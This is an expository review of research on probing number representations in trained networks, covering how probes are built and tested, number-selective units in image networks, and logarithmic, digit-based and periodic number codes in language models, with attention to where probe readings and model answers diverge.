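# Whether probed number representations in trained models match the models' answers

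## What is compared: the number inside a model and the number it answers

A neural network converts a picture or a text into long lists of activation values, and a pattern in those values may vary with the number of things in the picture. Researchers call such a pattern a number representation. They can read it with a small statistical model called a probe and compare the result with the network's answer. The two do not always agree. For example, a researcher might show 14 dots to a vision-language model (a network that takes images and text and replies in text) and ask how many there are. The model might answer 12, while a probe applied to its activations during the same run gives 14.

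The dot example is invented, but real cases resemble it. In *RepProbe* (Khoshnoodi and Bargal, 2026), video models counted repeated exercise movements, and the counts a probe recovered were more accurate than the models' answers.

### From the picture to the answer

The model splits its input into tokens, which are patches of the image or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer applies weights learned in training to the activations from the layer below and outputs new activations. The vector of activations at one layer and one position is called a hidden state. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) examines Llama-3-8B, a 32-layer language model whose hidden states each have 4,096 entries.

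After the last layer, a component called the language head converts the last hidden state into a score for every possible next token. The model emits a token and repeats the process until the output "12" is complete. Any step that turns a hidden state into an answer is a readout, so the language head and the probe are both readouts.

Different layers can favor different numbers during a single run. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) covers pictures whose true count differs from the familiar one. Many wrong answers matched the familiar count even though a probe at an intermediate layer had favored the true one.

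The weights stay fixed while the model answers but change during training, when engineers save copies of them called checkpoints. Running the same 14 dots through a series of checkpoints shows how the hidden state and the answer developed.

### How a probe is built and tested

Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the linear probe in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) to study what individual layers contribute. For a hidden state *h*, the probe computes *w·h + b*, where *w* is a list of weights, one for each entry of *h*, and *b* is a constant. Researchers can use the result directly as an estimate of the number, or they can give each candidate count its own *w* and *b* and choose the count with the highest result.

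Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, defines probing formally. The network *f* maps an input *x* to an answer, *f<sub>l</sub>(x)* is its hidden state at layer *l*, and the probe *g* maps *f<sub>l</sub>(x)* to the property of interest. The network stays frozen while the probe learns from its own labelled dataset. The probe's reported accuracy therefore depends on the probe and that dataset as well as on the network.

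To build the probe in the dot case, a researcher would run perhaps a thousand pictures with known counts through the frozen model, store one hidden state for each, and fit the weights so that the output matches the true counts. The researcher would then test the probe on held-out pictures, which were not used in the fitting. Held-out pictures are needed because a probe with many weights can fit its training data perfectly. Cacioli had 26 different numbers and 4,096 entries per hidden state, and a probe fitted the 26 numbers perfectly at every layer, so the fit could not be used to tell which layer held the number best.

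Khoshnoodi and Bargal used a method that transfers well to dots. They trained a linear probe with 20 possible outputs, for the counts 1 to 20, on 1,000 clips, using the final hidden state from which the language head produces its answer. No source video supplied clips to both the training and test sets. On Cosmos-Reason2-8B, an open video model, the probe missed the true count by 2.49 repetitions on average. They also retrained the probe on shuffled labels, which shows how well such a probe can do when there is nothing to learn. Its average miss was 6.57, no better than random guessing.

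If a probe passes such a test, the number is decodable, meaning that a probe can recover it from the hidden state, whether or not the network uses it. A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the number may be present in a form that this probe cannot read. El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) found in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* that a probe with a single numerical output could not reliably recover object counts from vision-language models, while a linear probe with separate weights for each count could.

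### Dots, numerals and Weber's law

Numerosity is how many items a scene or sequence contains. A network shown a picture of 14 dots has to derive the numerosity, because no symbol in the picture states it. The written numeral "14" poses a different problem, because it already encodes the quantity in digits. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) point out in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* that a string such as 911 can be a quantity or just a sequence of characters. The strings 100 and 200 differ by one substitution, although the second quantity is twice the first. When Marjieh and colleagues asked six language models how similar pairs of integers were, the judgments blended string distance and numerical distance.

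A probe can therefore go wrong by picking up the total area covered when the input is dots, or the digits when the input is numerals. A vision-language model that counts dots has to convert a numerosity into a numeral.

People and many other animals can estimate numerosity without counting, and their estimates obey Weber's law. Lorenzi, Perrino and Vallortigara (2021), in *Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains*, review the evidence in species from primates to honeybees. Under Weber's law, how easily two quantities can be told apart depends on their ratio, not their difference. Telling 14 dots from 12 is about as hard as telling 28 from 24, and telling 6 from 4 is easier than telling 16 from 14.

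The law helps in judging how serious the wrong answer in the dot case is. Cacioli illustrates the Weber fraction, a measure of this kind of precision, with a value of 0.20, meaning that two quantities must differ by about 20% for an observer to tell them apart at threshold. Fourteen exceeds twelve by about 17%, so for a system with that precision, answering 12 when shown 14 dots is ordinary imprecision, whereas answering 12 when shown 40 would need another explanation.

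Lorenzi and colleagues describe two accounts of why Weber's law holds. Either the internal scale is linear and the noise grows with the number, or the scale is logarithmic and the noise is constant. Because both accounts fit the behavioral data, Lorenzi and colleagues turn to the neural encoding to decide between them. In an artificial network, researchers can record that encoding directly.

### Three claims that need different evidence

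The statement "the model knows there are 14 dots but fails to say so" often combines three separate claims about the dot case. The first is that a probe can decode the number from the model's hidden states. The second is that the sharpness of the representation, meaning how well the hidden states for nearby numbers separate relative to their spread, rises and falls with performance. The third is that the probe's reading and the model's answer draw on a shared code, meaning a single representation on which both depend.

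Showing that a number can be decoded from a model requires testing the probe on many held-out pictures across a range of counts, because a probe that is typically off by two will still give 14 for some pictures of 14 dots by luck. It also requires a baseline. Belinkov notes that a probe can extract a good deal of information even from networks with random weights, so a high score from a trained network may be due less to its training than it appears.

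If every dot in a picture has the same size, 14 dots cover more area than 12, and a probe could score well by reading area rather than number. *NumerosityVLM* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with several versions of its test images. In one, each object has a fixed size, so total area grows with the count. In another, the total area stays fixed and the objects shrink as their number rises. A third keeps the perimeter of the region the objects occupy roughly constant.

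Some of the counting may also be done by the probing method rather than the network. In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) used a probe on pictures of Go boards to decide, for each image token separately, whether a black stone was there. They added up the decisions to get what they call the hidden number. That sum is good evidence that the network registers each stone, but it does not by itself establish that any hidden state contains the total, because the addition happened outside the network.

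**Sharpness and performance.** Even if the probe passes all of this, the researcher has only one sharpness value and one accuracy value from one network, which isn't enough to show a trend. To claim that sharpness and accuracy vary together, the researcher has to measure both in several networks, or at several checkpoints of one network, using the same pictures each time.

A model's internal representation of number can fail to match its answers. In *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared an untrained copy of AlexNet, an image-classification network, with a copy trained on natural photographs. With training, an index of how selectively the number-tuned units responded rose from 0.569 to 0.948, while accuracy at picking the larger of two dot arrays rose from 84.5% to 85.4%. I would not read too much into these figures, because the index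 describes single units and the choices came from a classifier that Cho and colleagues fitted to the network's activity, since AlexNet does not produce numerical answers itself.

Evidence from language models points in the other direction. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked seven open models to pick the larger of two numerals, one of them in scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. Models whose early layers gave more accurate probes also tended to answer more accurately. However, probe accuracy is only a rough proxy for sharpness, and seven models is a small sample.

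**A shared code.** Sharpness and accuracy could rise together from checkpoint to checkpoint without either depending on the other, because training improves many things at once. In the dot case, the 14 might lie along directions in the hidden state (weighted combinations of its entries) that the language head barely uses, and the 12 might come from another source, such as a bias toward common numbers. Khoshnoodi and Bargal saw such a bias in their video models, where 10 made up 13.7% of the generated answers and 12 made up 7.6%.

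Probe accuracy cannot rule this out. El-Shangiti and colleagues trained one probe to predict the true count and another to predict the model's own answer, both on the same hidden states, and they stress that both can succeed while relying on different directions. Belinkov describes a more general warning from experiments by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, who trained models on data in which some property never varied. The property was useless for the task, but probes could still learn to predict it from the models' representations. The firmest evidence for a shared code comes from an intervention, a deliberate change to the hidden state. If moving the state along the probe's direction for 14 changes the answer from 12 to 14, the probe has found something the answer can depend on.

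### What depends on the distinction

When a model miscounts, either its representation or its readout may need improvement. If the correct count is nowhere in the hidden states, improving the language head won't help, and the fix has to come earlier, perhaps through finer image resolution or different training images. If the correct count is present in the state that the language head reads, the visual side may already be good enough. El-Shangiti and colleagues made use of the second possibility by training a probe to predict when a count would be wrong and asking the model again only in those cases. This raised accuracy by up to 15.6 percentage points without changing the weights.

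Fine-tuning can change both the representation and the readout, so a gain after fine-tuning does not show which of them caused the earlier errors. When Yuchi and colleagues fine-tuned their seven models on the comparison task, average accuracy rose from 57.3% to 91.6%. Adding a training term that pushed the hidden states to support a probe raised it to 94.8%.

The distinction also limits what a probe can show about a model. A probe can flag likely errors as long as its output correlates reliably with them. But we can conclude that a model has arrived at 14 internally and uses that value in its later computation only if the code is shared, which successful decoding alone does not show.

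A complete test takes the steps in an order that lets each rest on the one before:

1. Find the representation. Choose inputs in which the count does not travel with area, duration or digit length, and look for the layers and positions where a probe recovers the number on held-out items, with shuffled labels and an untrained network for comparison.
2. Measure how sharp it is, and name the measure.
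3. Set the probe's reading beside the network's answer for each item, using hidden states from the run that produced the answer.
4. Repeat the measurements across models and checkpoints to learn whether sharpness and performance move together.
5. Check whether the reading and the answer rely on the same directions in the hidden state.
6. Change the hidden state along those directions and watch the answer, with random changes of equal size as a control.

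## Finding number representations in image networks

Much of the method for finding number representations comes from work on convolutional networks, which classify photographs by applying small filters across the image in successive layers. These networks output object categories rather than counts, so researchers look for number representations in the responses of the networks' units. A unit is a single entry of a hidden state, and its response to a picture is that entry's value.

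Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, modelled their procedure on experiments with monkeys, including the number of pictures. Their network had eight convolutional layers and was trained on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. It correctly classified 49.9% of 50,000 new photographs, compared with the 0.1% expected from guessing. The task did not require counting. Nasr and colleagues then removed the classification stage and examined the 37,632 units of the last remaining layer.

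### Making the dot arrays

No single set of pictures can hold dot size, total area and spacing all fixed while the number changes. If every dot has a radius of 7 pixels, one dot covers about 150 pixels and 30 dots cover about 4,600. Fixing the total at 1,200 pixels removes that cue, but each of 30 dots then shrinks to 40 pixels. Researchers therefore draw several sets, so that a cue that follows number in one set does not follow it in another. Nasr and colleagues used these:

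| Set | What stays fixed | What still changes with number |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Dot radius, about 7 pixels | Total area grows |
| Control 1 | Total area (1,200 pixels) and average distance between dots (90 to 100 pixels) | Each dot shrinks |
| Control 2 | The outline around the whole group, for more than four items | Items crowd closer together |

The items in the second control set also varied in shape, with rectangles, ellipses and triangles among the circles. The numbers were 1 and the even numbers from 2 to 30. Each set had seven pictures for each number, for a total of 336 pictures across all sets.

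### Selecting units with an analysis of variance

The researcher shows every picture to the frozen network and stores the response of each unit. A two-way analysis of variance then splits the variation in a unit's responses into parts. For picture *k* with number *n* from set *s*, it models the response as

*r<sub>nsk</sub> = μ + α<sub>n</sub> + β<sub>s</sub> + γ<sub>ns</sub> + ε<sub>nsk</sub>*

Here *μ* is the unit's average response, *α* is the effect of number and *β* is the effect of the stimulus set. The interaction, *γ*, is large when number affects the response differently in different sets. The remainder, *ε*, is the variation among pictures that share a number and a set. The analysis compares each effect with this remainder and gives a p-value, the probability of an effect at least that large if the true effect were zero.

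Nasr and colleagues kept a unit if number significantly affected its response (p < 0.01) and neither the stimulus set nor the interaction between number and set did. A unit that only tracked total area would fail because its response would rise with number in the standard set but stay flat in the first control set, which is an interaction. In total, 3,601 units passed, or 9.6% of the layer.

### Tuning curves and a readout

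The next step is to plot each selected unit's average response against number. The number at the peak is the unit's preferred number. In this network, responses fell off gradually on both sides of the peak, much as they do in neurons of the monkey prefrontal cortex. The width of the curve can measure how sharply a unit is tuned. The preferred numbers covered the whole range but very unevenly, with 1,110 units preferring 1 and only 19 preferring 22.

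Tuning curves describe single units, so researchers also train a readout to test what the units can support together. Nasr and colleagues fed the responses of the selected units into a small network and trained it to judge whether two pictures showed the same number. When the numbers differed, one was 0.4, 0.7, 1.3 or 1.6 times the other. On new pictures, the small network was right 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and it made more errors when the numbers were close together or large. When it was wrong, the units responded to their preferred numbers at 91% of the level on correct trials. This links the units' responses to a judgment, but the judgment came from a network that the researchers had added.

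A simpler readout compares two arrays. *Probabilistic Models and Generative Neural Networks* describes an early version by Stoianov and Zorzi, who trained a network on images of varying numbers of objects and fitted a linear readout to its top-level activity. Such a readout can take the hidden states *h₁* and *h₂* for the two arrays, compute *w·(h₁ − h₂) + b*, and choose the first array if the result is positive. The researcher then scores the readout on held-out pairs.

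### Selective units without training, and the sample-size objection

DeWind, in *The number sense is an emergent property*, also reported a number sense in a network trained for object recognition. Kim, Jang and colleagues later found number-selective units in an untrained copy of AlexNet, as they reported in *Visual number sense in untrained deep neural networks* (2021). Their finding weakens the natural conclusion that number detectors are a by-product of learning to recognize objects. KAIST, the Korean university that publicized the work, presents it as evidence that innate cognitive functions can arise from the wiring between layers, without learning.

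Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, concluded that the number detectors reported by Nasr and colleagues were an artifact of using a few hundred pictures to test tens of thousands of units. They rebuilt the experiment and varied the number of pictures for each combination of number and set. With seven pictures, 9.6% of units had passed the test, but about 2% passed with 20 pictures and none with 80. They also ran the original test on a network with random weights, and 12.8% of its units passed, more than in the trained network. These units had tuning curves like those of monkey neurons, but most of them also stopped passing as the number of pictures grew.

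A larger sample makes every part of the test more sensitive, so a real effect of number becomes easier to detect. A unit can therefore drop out only because its number effect was a fluke or because the extra pictures revealed an effect of the stimulus set or an interaction. At a threshold of 0.01, flukes should make up only about 1% of units if the test's assumptions hold. Most of the lost units therefore probably did respond to number, but also responded slightly to size, area or spacing, and seven pictures per combination were too few to reveal it. The original procedure counted units as free of such effects when the test had merely failed to detect them.

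On this reading, the objection succeeds against the claim that some units respond only to number, but it is much weaker against the claim that the layer carries information about number. For a criterion that doesn't change with the sample, researchers can use effect sizes and keep units in which number explains a large share of the variance and the stimulus set explains very little.

Zhang and Wu's other experiment supports this reading, though they did not present it that way. They trained a network with the same architecture to name the number of dots, using 9,600 dot pictures. On new pictures of the same kind it was right 95.6% of the time, and about 60% of its units still passed the test with 100 pictures per combination, so large samples do not automatically eliminate selective units. Then they made the dots vary 50% more in size. With 100 pictures per combination, the share of selective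 units fell to zero, and accuracy fell to 64.2%. Zhang and Wu stress how badly the network generalized, which is fair, since a preschooler could still count slightly larger dots. But with 16 possible answers, guessing would have been right only about 6% of the time, so the network still named the correct number far more often than chance when no unit passed the test.

*Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* still describes tuned units as emerging in both trained and untrained networks. Brandes, Groot and Alhama (2025), in *CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity*, tested a possible defense of the original claim. The defense is that a network trained on photographs has never seen anything like a dot array, so it might represent number only in pictures closer to its training data. They rendered everyday objects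 such as bottles and donuts in groups of 1 to 30, and trained one network to name the objects, a second to name the number and a third to do both. The test set had 1,000 pictures per number.

The defense failed, at least for single units. In the object network, 147 of 37,632 units (0.39%) passed the test, fewer than the roughly 370 that would pass by chance if no unit had a real effect. The network trained only on number had just 19 selective units, and the one trained on both tasks had 71. Yet these two networks classified number fairly well, scoring 0.64 and 0.69 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the object network did poorly despite having the most selective units.

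### How a probe can succeed where few units are selective

A population probe reads many units at once and can use units that the analysis of variance excludes. Suppose one unit's response equals the number of dots plus their total area, and another's equals the area alone. The analysis of variance excludes both, because both respond to area. A linear probe can recover the number exactly by subtracting the second response from the first. But this subtraction happens outside the network, as does the addition in the Go-board test of Pang and colleagues.

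Many weak signals can also add up to a strong one. Suppose the average responses to 12 and 14 dots differ by only a tenth of a standard deviation in each of 400 units. One unit alone barely distinguishes the two numbers. But if the units' noise is independent, the sum of their responses separates the numbers by 2 standard deviations, because the signal grows 400-fold and the noise only 20-fold. Real units share some of their noise, so the gain is usually smaller.

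Evidence from realistic images fits this account. In *Trained deep neural network models of the ventral visual pathway encode numerosity*, Chapalain, Thirion and Eger (2024) tested networks on photorealistic scenes. Brandes and colleagues summarize the results as showing that number in these scenes could not be decoded above chance from units selected with dot arrays, and that number decoding from an object-trained network improved when the selective units were left out. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes* likewise describes a group code for number that emerges with exposure to pictures, without training on number.

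The results of Brandes and colleagues seem to contradict this, since they could not decode number well from any layer of their object network. They suggest that the difference may be due to the difficulty of the task. They used 16 closely spaced numbers, while Chapalain, Thirion and Eger used six widely spaced ones. A claim that number can be decoded from a layer is therefore incomplete unless it lists the numbers the probe had to distinguish.

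### Tuned units and monotonic units

Some units' responses rise or fall as the number grows, rather than peaking at a preferred number. Researchers call these monotonic or summation units, and some earlier models of number built tuned units from them.

One good monotonic unit is enough to compare two arrays, because the array with the larger response has more dots (or fewer, if the response falls with number). Deciding whether an array has exactly 14 dots is harder, because a threshold on a rising response separates small numbers from large ones but cannot pick out a number in the middle. A probe with separate weights for each count can identify such a number. If the unit's response is *r*, the probe can give each count *k* the score *k·r − k²/2*, which is highest for the count nearest to *r*. With a response of 14, the score is 98 for 14 and 96 for both 12 and 16. The margin is small, so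 the method needs a response with little noise.

A tuned unit, by contrast, is more useful for identifying a number than for comparing two. A strong response from a unit that prefers 14 is direct evidence of about 14 dots. But 12 dots and 16 dots produce similar, weaker responses, so that unit alone can't be used to determine which of two arrays has more dots. Comparison requires a set of units with different preferences and a readout that gives more weight to the units that prefer larger numbers.

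Units whose responses rise or fall with number can also feed into units tuned to a particular number. For example, if one unit's response rises up to 14 dots and then levels off, and another's stays level up to 14 and then falls, their sum peaks at 14. Kim and colleagues traced the tuning in their untrained network to sums of this general kind, with the rising and falling units in earlier layers.

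Nasr and colleagues concluded the opposite. Only 0.5% of the units in their final layer were monotonic, as were 2.3% of those two layers earlier. When they silenced the monotonic units in the last three layers, the tuned units looked much the same and accuracy on the matching task fell only from 81% to 77%. The two results may conflict less than they seem to. Nasr and colleagues counted a unit as monotonic only if it passed the analysis of variance, preferred 1 or 30, and had a nearly straight tuning curve. Units whose responses level off could fail to meet this definition, and the silencing left earlier layers intact.

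The range of numbers tested can also blur the distinction. A unit whose response would keep rising up to 50 dots will appear to prefer 30 if the largest array has 30. Preferences clustered at the ends of the range are a warning sign. Nasr and colleagues found 133 units that preferred 30, compared with 21 that preferred 24, and the selective units in Brandes and colleagues' number-trained network preferred only 28 or 30. Adding larger arrays would show whether the peaks stay in place.

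### How the search goes wrong

The most common error is mistaking another property of the picture for number. *Numerosity tuning in human association cortices and local image contrast representations* describes a long-running debate over whether number tuning in the brain reflects density or fine-grained contrast rather than number, and finds that the evidence increasingly favors number. Standard controls don't always catch this error. Lorenzi and colleagues recount an experiment in which bees seemed to learn to discriminate numbers under conventional procedures, but further controls showed that they were relying on continuous quantities.

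If a readout is less accurate when number and area conflict, it may be tracking area. To test for this, the array with more dots should cover more area in half of the test pairs and less in the other half. A readout of area alone will do well on the first half and fall below chance on the second, but its average accuracy over both may look like a mediocre sense of number.

Cho and colleagues ran a test of this type with number as the interfering cue. They trained a linear readout on AlexNet's activity to choose the array with the higher proportion of white dots. For the copy of AlexNet trained on photographs, the readout was 78.9% accurate when the correct array also had more white dots and 60.6% accurate when it had fewer. The readout evidently relied on the count when it should have used the proportion.

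A subtler mistake is to use the same pictures to select units and to plot their responses. Even a unit whose responses are pure noise will have a highest average response to some number, which is called its preferred number. If a researcher groups noisy units by preferred number and averages their responses, each group's curve will peak at that number because of how the groups were formed. Noise would not produce a gradual slope on either side of the peak, so the slope is better evidence than the peak. Researchers can avoid the mistake by choosing the units and their preferred numbers with half of the pictures and plotting the curves with the other half. If the peaks shrink or move, the selection produced them. Choosing the best of many layers by its accuracy on the test pictures is the same kind of mistake.

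Finally, an untrained network may score almost as well as the trained one, as in the comparison task of Cho and colleagues. Their untrained copy was right 79.5% to 84.7% of the time across eight combinations of dot color and background. Random filters preserve much of an image, and AlexNet's last convolutional layer gives a readout 43,264 values. A harder task can reveal a difference between the networks. When the count of white dots conflicted with their proportion, the untrained copy fell to chance (49.9%), while the trained copy stayed about ten points higher.

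## Finding number representations in language models

Language models receive numbers as text, so what a researcher can find depends first on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Llama 3 has a single token for each integer from 0 to 999, while Mistral 7B uses one token per digit. With language models, researchers usually fit a probe to the whole hidden state instead of looking for selective units. They have to choose a token, a layer, a sentence to put the number in, a quantity to predict and a type of probe. Much of the apparent disagreement among published accounts of how language models represent numbers comes from these choices.

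### Choosing the token, the layer and the sentence

A typical language model computes the hidden state at each token from that token and the ones before it. If the tokenizer splits a numeral into digits, the state at the first digit can't contain the whole number. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (Zhu, Dai and Sui, 2024) found that the value builds up token by token. In a number such as 12345678, a probe could recover roughly 12 at the second digit and roughly 123 at the third. The last digit is therefore the earliest token where a probe could find the complete value. In LLaMA-2-7B, probes could also recover the value at later tokens of the question, though less accurately at the final one.

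In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) used prompts that set a few numbers equal to themselves and ended with a new number and an equals sign. They took the hidden state at that last equals sign, and only for numbers that the model then repeated correctly. Keeping only these numbers ensures that the model had processed them, but it also discards the cases in which a probe's output and the model's answer might differ.

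Probe accuracy also depends on the layer. In the first layer of LLaMA-2-7B, Zhu and colleagues' probe gave numbers of the same length nearly the same value, so it was mostly detecting the number of digits. By layer 10 the predictions were close to the true values, but by layer 30 they were noisier. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) covers every layer of six models, and most of the accuracies below 80% came from the first or last layer.

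The surrounding text can change the representation too. Marjieh and colleagues tested how well their models' similarity judgments could be explained by the logarithmic distance between two quantities and by the edit distance, the number of character changes between their numerals. On average, the logarithmic distance alone explained 61% of the variance, the edit distance alone 21%, and the two together 73%. When the prompt wrapped each numeral in *str()*, which marks text in programming, the logarithmic distance alone explained 41% and the edit distance 31%. With *int()*, which marks an integer, they explained 65% and 16%. A probe fitted in one kind of sentence may therefore describe the number poorly in another.

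### A linear probe for a logarithmic value

The title of Zhu and colleagues' paper is easy to misread, because their probe is linear in the hidden state but predicts log₂ *n* instead of *n*. They chose log₂ *n* because the numbers cover such a wide range that regression on *n* could give erroneous results. The probe therefore recovers a logarithmic scale, on which each doubling covers the same distance, so 100 and 200 are as far apart as 1,000 and 2,000. Yuchi and colleagues also trained their probe to predict log₂ *n*, using the hidden state from the last token of each numeral.

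Zhu and colleagues generated 9,000 addition problems, 1,000 for each length from 2 to 10 digits. They fitted their probes with ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. On two LLaMA-2 models and Mistral 7B, the probes' predictions correlated very highly with the true values at every layer, but fewer than half of the predictions were within 1% of the true value.

These results are compatible because the numbers span such a wide range. In a sample like this one, the number of digits accounts for about 99% of the variance in log₂ *n*, so a probe that detected only digit count would score extremely well. Even a probe that explained 99.99% of the variance would typically be off by about 6%. A high correlation over many orders of magnitude is therefore weak evidence that a model's hidden states distinguish 5,678 from 5,700.

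As a control, Zhu and colleagues paired each problem with a random number of the same length and trained probes to predict that number instead. A probe that detected only length would have predicted the real and random numbers equally well, but the probes for the real inputs did better.

They also compared the linear probe with a small neural network, which did no better, and concluded that the encoding is linear or nearly so. This is weaker evidence because the network could easily have missed a more complicated encoding. It had about a million weights for a hidden state of 4,096 entries, but only about 7,200 training problems.

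### How compressed is the number line?

AlQuabeh and colleagues looked directly at the spacing. They sampled the numbers from 1 to 20 and numbers close to 100, 1,000, 10,000 and so on, then projected the hidden states onto a single line in two ways. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the states vary most, without using the numbers' values. Partial least squares (PLS) finds the direction along which the states vary most closely with the true numbers.

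Their spacing index, β, is the factor by which the gap between neighboring groups grows at each step. On an evenly spaced line, the gap from 1,000 to 10,000 is ten times the gap from 100 to 1,000, so β is 10. On a logarithmic line, the gaps are equal and β is 1. A value below 1 means the spacing is even more compressed than on a logarithmic line.

With PCA, β ranged from 0.54 in Pythia-2.8B to 1.33 in LLaMA-3.2-1B. In five of the six models, the numbers were nearly in order along the line, with rank correlations of at least 0.93. In LLaMA-3.1-8B the rank correlation was only 0.41, so its β of 1.14 is not very informative. With PLS, β was between 1.15 and 4.65 in five models and 14.87 in Mistral 7B, where the estimate was very uncertain.

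AlQuabeh and colleagues' own index suggests that PCA and PLS both recovered a compressed line in five of the six models, though the degree of compression differed between the methods. They go further and conclude that only PCA shows systematic compression and that a supervised probe such as PLS can hide it. But when β is 2, the gaps double at steps where even spacing would make them grow tenfold, which is still strong compression.

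A bigger problem is that sampling numbers around powers of ten makes it hard to separate logarithmic magnitude from token count, because a number's base-10 logarithm is roughly its digit count. AlQuabeh and colleagues anticipated this and repeated the analysis with random letter strings of matching length. The main direction explained more of the variance for numbers than for letters in every model. But in Pythia-2.8B, the letter strings had a rank correlation of 0.89 and a β of 0.53, almost the same as the 0.94 and 0.54 for numbers. Some of the apparent number line in that model may therefore reflect string length. A cleaner test would compare numbers of the same length, for example by checking whether 1,000 and 2,000 are represented as far apart as 4,000 and 8,000.

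Numeral length can't explain results from prompts that contain no numerals. AlQuabeh and colleagues also asked models for celebrities' birth years and the populations of places, and applied PLS to the hidden state at the question mark. The birth years were largely in order in Llama-3.1-8B (rank correlation 0.84) but not in Llama-3.2-1B (0.03). For populations, the correlations were 0.63 in the 8B model and 0.62 in the 1B model. A model that represents written numerals in order along a line may therefore not do the same for every quantity it recalls.

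### One circle for each decimal digit

A logarithmic number line explains rough comparisons better than it explains exact arithmetic. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2025) started from the mistakes Llama 3 8B made when adding several numbers. About 80% of the wrong sums had only one wrong digit, and it was often not the last. If the right answer was 833, the model was more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831. Noise on a number line would mostly produce answers close to the correct one, so they proposed that the model represents each digit separately.

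To test this, they placed the ten possible values of a digit around a circle, 36° apart. For a digit *d*, the probe has two outputs, which it learns to match to

cos(2π*d*/10) and sin(2π*d*/10).

Each digit position has its own probe. The researcher converts the probe's two outputs back to an angle and reads off the digit, then combines the digits to get the whole number. For 27, the tens digit lies at 72° and the units digit at 252°.

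Levy and Geva trained probes on 1,800 of the numbers from 1 to 2,000 and tested them on the other 200. The probes recovered every digit correctly for 91% of the test numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, averaged over all but the first few layers. They then trained new probes on the digits of the same numbers in other bases. Accuracy in base 5 was 67% for Llama and 72% for Mistral, and none of the other new bases passed 16%.

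The advantage of base 10 is real, even over bases that need the same number of digits. The number 2,000 has four digits in bases 9, 10 and 11, but bases 9 and 11 scored only 7% to 12%. The advantage appeared both in the model with a token for each integer up to 999 and in the model with a token for each digit. The comparison isn't quite fair to small bases, because every digit had to be right and 2,000 has eleven digits in base 2.

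A probe that read the whole number from a single circle of 2,000 positions failed more than 99% of the time. Levy and Geva take this as evidence that models don't represent a number's value directly. However, neighboring positions on the circle are only 0.18° apart, so the failure rules out a very precise circular representation but not a rough one. Zhu and colleagues' probes were similarly imprecise.

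### Quantities mixed with strings

Marjieh and colleagues checked whether the mixture in the models' judgments was also present in the hidden states. In Llama-3.1-8B, they trained one linear probe to predict the logarithmic distance between two numbers and another to predict their edit distance, both from the hidden state at the last token of the similarity prompt. The logarithmic-distance probe's predictions correlated 0.92 with logarithmic distance and 0.39 with edit distance. The edit-distance probe's predictions correlated 0.65 with edit distance and 0.53 with logarithmic distance.

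Some overlap is unavoidable because numbers close together often share digits. Even so, a map built from the logarithmic probe showed bands where numbers with matching digits appeared too similar.

The mixture also affected models' answers to practical questions. Marjieh and colleagues asked, for example, which of two test tubes, at 685 and 791 parts per million, was closer to a required 785. Llama-3.1-8B chose the option with more matching digits in 37% of such three-digit problems and 47% of five-digit ones. GPT-4o did so in 0.02% and 0.41%, respectively.

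Digit circles alone would produce something like this mixture. Changing 785 to 685 moves only the hundreds digit, by one step on its circle, while changing it to 791 moves two digits. If every circle had equal weight in the comparison, 685 would therefore be closer to 785 than 791 would.

### Periodic features

A circle is one case of a periodic feature, which takes the same value again each time the number increases by a fixed amount, the period *T*. The periodic code for a number *n* consists of the pair

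cos(2π*n*/*T*) and sin(2π*n*/*T*)

for each of several periods. In language models the prominent periods are 2, 5 and 10. For *n* = 27 the code is:

| Period | Remainder of 27 | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 180° | −1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 144° | −0.809 | 0.588 |
| 10 | 7 | 252° | −0.309 | −0.951 |

Periods 2 and 5 already determine the last digit of 27, because 7 is the only digit that is odd and leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. The numbers 37 and 127 have the same six values as 27, so identifying 27 also requires longer periods or a separate representation of magnitude.

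Probes designed for periodic representations do well. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that they decode numbers almost perfectly from the embeddings of several models, though OLMo 2 32B was an exception. An embedding is the vector a model assigns to a token before the first layer. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, which used numbers in ordinary sentences, the periodic probe was not systematically worse than other types of probe in any of the six models.

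Researchers often detect periodic features with a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly the embeddings repeat at each period as the numbers go up. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system tested, from large language models to word embeddings from the previous decade. The peaks also appeared in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often.

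They then trained linear probes to predict *n* mod *T*, the remainder when *n* is divided by *T*. The table gives the results for *T* = 10, where the remainder is the last digit of *n*, for systems all trained on the same 10 billion tokens of text. The score κ rescales accuracy so that 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| System | κ for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Transformer, the usual design for language models | 85 |
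| Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent design | 78 |
| word2vec, a classical word embedding | 29 |
| LSTM, an older recurrent design | near 0 |
| Number frequencies alone | near 0 |

All five have the Fourier peaks. When Fu, Zhou and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with a random draw that preserved the overall frequencies, a Transformer still developed the peaks, but its κ fell to chance. Number frequencies are therefore enough to produce the peaks, but usable remainders depend on the context in which numbers appear. Training on addition can also produce usable remainders. Transformers trained only on sums of up to nine digits, which span several tokens, developed nearly perfect remainders, but those trained on single-token sums usually did not.

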